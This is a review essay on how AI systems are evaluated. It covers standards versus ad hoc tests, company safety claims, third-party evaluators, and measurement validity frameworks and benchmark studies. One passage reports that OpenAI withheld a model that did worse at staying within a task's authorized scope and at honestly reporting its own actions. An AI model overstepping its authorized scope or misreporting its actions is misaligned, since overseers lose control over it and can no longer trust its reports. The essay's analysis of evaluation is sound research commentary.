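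NIST defines a documentary standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognized body. Most standards are voluntary, so they work only if people accept them as legitimate. Standards bodies earn that acceptance partly through their procedures. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting rules, requirements for balanced representation and policies for dealing with opposing views, while the Internet Engineering Task Force requires only "rough consensus".

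In other industries, an evaluation checks a product against a standard that people agreed on beforehand. In car crash testing, for example, the parties first agree how much force the dummy's chest may take, and then a laboratory tests the car. In AI, the test often comes first, and people use the score in place of an agreed standard. If a chatbot refuses 92% of dangerous requests, people still have to decide whether that is enough.

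Abdu and Jacobs describe how comparing tests to standards lends the tests authority. People see standards as neutral and stable, so the tests look objective. Experts write standards, so a test labeled "fairness" seems to come from people who understand fairness. Standards also apply universally, so a test seems to work equally well for every group. Yet developers release evaluations ad hoc, often in isolation and with little concern for conflicts of interest. There are also so many tests, and so little agreement about them, that a company can choose the ones that suit it.

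On this account, the companies that build AI benefit most. If evaluations are as legitimate as standards, the people who write them must be as qualified as standard setters, so a company that publishes a test for child safety or election misinformation appears to be an authority on those subjects. Regulators lose influence, as do specialists in consumer protection, civil rights and privacy.

Abdu and Jacobs cite Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as one example. Amodei compared AI with aircraft and cars, said AI testing was far less developed, and called for funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation. The passage they quote supports another reading at least as well, because Amodei wanted the funding so that "a testing and auditing regime" would be effective.

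Abdu and Jacobs do not think making evaluations more like standards would solve the problem, since it could strengthen the authority they object to. They want policymakers to ensure that meaningful standards come before evaluations. Experts in the relevant harms and people affected by the systems should help operationalize the concepts, and the process should represent the public interest, both during design and after deployment. Regulators would then have to ask both whether a system meets its goals and whether those goals serve the public.

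Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that industry has captured standards before, for instance by backing complicated ones that kept competitors out. But consensus also takes time, and the private consortia that emerged around the 1980s produced standards faster by skipping the broad deliberation that Abdu and Jacobs value. Their essay does not explain how a full consensus process could keep up with models that companies replace within months.

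### Company safety claims as marketing

Abdu and Jacobs's sharpest charge in the essay is that companies' public assertions about safety "act first and foremost as marketing". OpenAI, for example, lists child safety, privacy, bias and election misinformation among the areas where it evaluates risk. A leaderboard on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, lets visitors tick boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness". Anthropic writes of the continued existence of humankind. The evidence for the charge is mostly the companies' own public statements, which show that the claims are broad and the expertise behind them ill-defined, but not what the companies do with their test results.

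Evaluations are not only promotional, since they can also lead a company to withhold a product. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of its safety bar, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

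So at least some company evaluations guide expensive decisions, and the charge that evaluations are marketing is too broad if it includes them. The argument about authority still holds, because OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and judged the result. Comparing the new model with the previous one also shows only that the new one was worse, not whether the old one was safe enough.

Outside evaluators could provide a check, but companies show little public sign of acting on their findings. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations. They classed 179 of these as significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and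 attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of 211 adverse findings, with binding action in one case. The 86% is itself a proxy, because a company that fixed a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator would count as not having responded. The figure is therefore better evidence about public accountability than about safety.

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed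 the choice of partners but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Even if evaluators were independent of the companies, it would still be unclear whose priorities their tests reflect. Curi (2026) noted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement, and Abdu and Jacobs similarly say the AI safety community uses evaluations to legitimize its politics. Government testers also face pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. In its letter, the Forum asks for several evaluation organizations with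 differing viewpoints, each with deep technical expertise. Abdu and Jacobs also want specialists in the harms, and the people exposed to them, to help decide what the tests measure.

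## Evaluating generative AI as social-science measurement, 2024–2026

Outsiders can help decide what a test measures only if its makers have written down what they want it to measure. Jacobs and 19 coauthors made writing this down central to their proposal for tests of generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request). *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) presents a short workshop version. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) presents the full argument and was published at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Hanna Wallach is the first author and Jacobs the last, and 17 of the 20 authors worked at Microsoft Research.

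They argue that reasoning, stereotyping and harm to users are abstract and often contested, like democracy, ideology and media bias, which social scientists have measured for over fifty years. The paper therefore adapts Adcock and Collier's scheme from political science and uses their term "concept" where *Measurement and Fairness* used "construct".

### From a concept to a score

The scheme has four levels. The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups, in the outputs of a system built on a language model.

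| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings people attach to an idea | Every social group and every sense of "demeaning" |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition of which observable phenomena count and how they combine | Counts of particular linguistic patterns aimed at chosen groups, added together |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures and materials that produce measurements | Annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up |
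| Measurements | The resulting values | A number for each output |

*Systematization* leads from the first level to the second, *operationalization* from the second to the third, and *application* from the third to the fourth. The 2025 paper added a fourth process, *interrogation*, which means checking the instruments and measurements for validity and revising whatever fails.

To systematize the concept, the team might choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might then define the concept as text that has dehumanizing associations or threatens people's sense of dignity. This definition is still too vague for counting instances. Research in sociolinguistics and social psychology describes more specific patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, or calling for its members to be treated like animals. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*,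 a variable that records how many times the pattern occurs in an output. The output's score is the sum of its indicators.

Wallach and colleagues decide who will do the counting in a separate, later step, because a policymaker or a member of one of the groups can dispute a list of patterns but would struggle to find the same choices inside a classifier.

Operationalization comes next. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, group members know them from experience, and crowdworkers cost the least but may need more training. Whoever does the work needs guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to find where they disagree.

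Application also requires choosing which outputs to measure. A sample from ordinary use shows how often a typical user would see demeaning text, while a sample from people trying to provoke the system helps developers find its weak points. An unreleased system has no ordinary users. Replaying prompts from another product doesn't solve this, because what people type depends on what the system has just told them. Developers can simulate users, but they then have to validate the simulation too.

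The last step combines the annotators' flags into scores. Suppose annotators flag 3, 0 and 1 patterns in three outputs, for a total of 4. The flags in the first output mark mild remarks comparing older people to worn-out machines, and the flag in the third marks a call to treat disabled people like animals. By simple addition, the first output scores as three times as demeaning as the third. Structural validity concerns whether that is the right formula. If a severe pattern counted five times as much as a mild one, the third output would score 5 and the first would still score 3, but someone would have to justify the weight of five. The 2024 version used yes-or-no labels, which would score these outputs 1, 0 and 1, treating the mild and severe cases as equal.

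Interrogation tests both the definition and the instruments against the aspects of validity from *Measurement and Fairness*. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", which is a fault in the definition. An auditor might find a fault in an instrument, such as a bug that drops one indicator from the sum. If the annotators' counts differ from those of a classifier trained on the same patterns, the problem probably lies in one of the instruments, because both use the same definition. Comparing the annotators' counts with a measure of hostile text is harder to interpret. The two should overlap, since demeaning text is often hostile, but a near-perfect match would suggest that the annotators were just flagging hostility.

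### What existing benchmarks leave undefined

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go directly from the background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define a stereotype only in general terms, and both relied on crowdworkers, who had to decide for themselves what counted as one. One worker might include the statement that women are on average shorter than men and another might leave it out because it is true, so a model's score mixes both opinions in unknown proportions.

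Tests of mathematical reasoning differ in their stated aims. MATH is meant to test "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath is meant to gauge AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Neither explains how correct answers relate to reasoning. There is also some evidence that scores on such tests can partly reflect what was in a model's training data. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models' results on numerical problems correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in that data. For example, a model might multiply by 24 more reliably than by 23 because it has seen 24 more often.

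Even if a benchmark is a weak test of mathematical ability, other evidence can still show that AI can do mathematics. AI systems have since proved theorems that had been open for years, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits that model with helping to solve long-open problems and with scoring 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Mathematicians or software can check a proof line by line, whether or not the benchmark is valid.

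The third case is regurgitation, when a system reproduces pieces of its training data word for word or nearly so. Lawyers care about this because of copyright and privacy. Anyone measuring it has to decide how long a piece must be, whether a translation counts, and whether to include only what an adversary could extract efficiently. Suppose a system reproduces four passages of 20, 35, 45 and 80 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. With a minimum of 30 tokens it has regurgitated three passages, and with a minimum of 50 only one. Both counts are correct, so a company and a plaintiff could each cite a different one.

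Jacobs puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim about an AI system. According to *Jacobs* (Hindi 2025), a University of Michigan news item, she told MIT Technology Review in May 2025 that people in academia and industry should "show that their system does what they say it does". She thought backing away from that would point to a weakness in the AI world. Her remarks appeared in an article about benchmarks such as SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in Python programs. Some developers train their models specifically to do well on it. The same standard applies to anyone who cites a low score as proof that a system lacks an ability.

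### Objections and replies

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", and that everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough now that people use these systems in more and more real settings, and that without a shared procedure it is hard to tell which results are comparable. This is a reason to want something better, but they don't show that their procedure leads to better decisions, because their demeaning-text example is hypothetical and they report no trial of the full procedure against ordinary practice.

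Other researchers say they already check their instruments against labeled data. Wallach and colleagues call this a very narrow form of validity, since commonly used labels may never have been validated. Their objection seems right for contested concepts. If annotators never thought of "inspirational" as demeaning, a classifier could match their labels 99% of the time and still miss every demeaning use of the word.

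A more basic objection is that testing AI isn't social science. The reply is that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so measuring the systems' behavior and effects means measuring something social. This argument is convincing for stereotyping or harm to users. It matters less for whether a program runs or a proof is correct, because these can be observed directly and need little conceptual definition.

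Wallach and colleagues accept the objection that getting the field to adopt the framework will take a lot of work. They reply that any real change would, and that computer scientists have benefited from similar separations before. In 1964, for example, IBM's engineers distinguished the logical structure of the System/360 computer from the hardware that carried it out. Wallach and colleagues also say that teams can use the framework without consulting social scientists or anyone else, though they recommend doing so when the stakes are high. This makes adoption easier, but a team that consults no one loses one of the framework's two main benefits, which was to bring in people with other kinds of expertise.

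The paper also advises developers against giving AI systems psychological tests designed for humans without adapting them, and it accepts that better measurements will not automatically improve policy.

### Benchmarks as compasses

A developer choosing between two versions of a model may need much less than all this. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate*, an essay for Stanford's AIMS Lab, that critics and defenders of benchmarks are talking about different uses of the same number. A benchmark can serve as a compass for developers deciding which system is better, or as a certificate to someone else that a system is good enough to trust.

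Koyejo's main evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs used to test image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. For example, three systems that scored 90%, 85% and 80% on the old test might score 78%, 72% and 66% on the new one. The old scores would still identify the best system, but a company that used them to promise customers 90% accuracy would be wrong.

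Koyejo calls this a proof of possibility. The order can break down when some developers train for the test more than others do. Errors also affect different people, since a developer misled by a compass usually wastes a training cycle, while a bad certificate can harm users who had no say in the test. Koyejo cites *Measurement and Fairness* for the construct validity that a certificate needs, so the essay narrows Jacobs's critique more than it contradicts it.

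Researchers can check whether benchmarks give consistent results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), including Wallach, Koyejo and Jacobs, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other.

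Capability tests mostly agreed with one another, but tests of reasoning often agreed with tests of knowledge as closely as with other tests of reasoning, so both may be measuring general ability. Safety tests agreed less, and correlations among those labeled as measuring bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content were often near or below zero. A developer who improves a model's rank on one bias test therefore has little reason to expect a better rank on another. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

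Desai and colleagues looked more closely at BBQ, a bias test that presents ambiguous situations. For example, it describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with the reasoning tests than the other bias tests did, with a difference in average correlation strength of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The researchers conclude that BBQ accuracy, often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, may measure reasoning rather than bias.

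The evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. The analysis does not control for general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once. The bias tests also correlate so weakly with one another that almost any test that tracks ability could appear more closely related to reasoning than to bias. Desai and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and also warn that weak correlations may occur because a concept such as bias has many sides, rather than because the tests are bad.

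### Influence on AI evaluation

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of the problem, reached similar conclusions without using Jacobs's work. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

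That last figure matters for rankings. Suppose two models score 84% and 82% on a test of 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The review also shows how a test can measure less than its name suggests. AIME, a mathematics competition that benchmark makers often reuse, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review.

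Bean and colleagues recommend defining the phenomenon, measuring only that phenomenon and justifying the link between it and the measurement, much as the position paper does. But they draw their account of construct validity from Cronbach and Meehl, Messick and other older sources, and cite nothing by Jacobs. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean recalls that an academic reviewer called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper", applied to AI. Even so, the survey's numbers suggest that many benchmark designers don't follow them.

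Direct influence is easier to trace in work on AI models that grade other models' answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes its seven aspects of validity from *Measurement and Fairness*. Developers usually defend these AI judges by showing that their grades correlate with human ones, which is an argument from convergent validity. The argument works only if the human grades are valid and the humans and AI judges are grading the same thing. For SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries, human graders rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later researchers had AI judges use scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one team's prompt did not define fluency.

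In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build on both *Measurement and Fairness* and the position paper, but they think this line of work focuses too much on designing good measures of a chosen concept. They ask what claim a score is meant to support, because a test that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a smaller claim. Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. If someone infers that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, a developer can check by testing it on them, because that ability is a *criterion*, something people can measure directly. The claim that the system reasons like a human expert is about a construct, so it needs evidence about common sense, adaptability and everything else the word "reasoning" covers.

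This correction is useful in practice because developers seldom get to design a new test for each decision. But it is smaller than it appears, since Wallach and colleagues already require a new validity check whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context, and Salaudeen and colleagues still need a definition of reasoning before they can judge the larger claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief that cites their framework, has since presented the argument to policymakers.

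Some of this influence has spread through a small group of collaborators. Angelina Wang, for example, coauthored the position paper, the study of 56 benchmarks, and *Measurement to Meaning*. The paper on AI judges is better evidence of wider uptake because it shares no authors with the position paper.

### A test on real work

The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance on real work, an approach that fits Jacobs's argument, though she did not make the connection herself. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it expects of its staff. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on these tasks.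 Their explanations for why benchmark scores and real work diverge include that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train for them.

Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models all fell short of the employee standard. The six included the two models that top Epoch's index. In Koyejo's terms, the index may still work as a compass, but ranking first on it does not certify that a model can do this work.

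This can happen even if the index is right, because it compares models with one another, not with Epoch's staff. A single total can also hide different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the earlier Astra model led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The work tasks have limits too, since they come from one organization whose staff also set the standard, and meeting 65% of a grading rubric is not the same as doing 65% of a job. They are still the better guide for a company whose work resembles Epoch's, but other companies would have to build their own version of the test.
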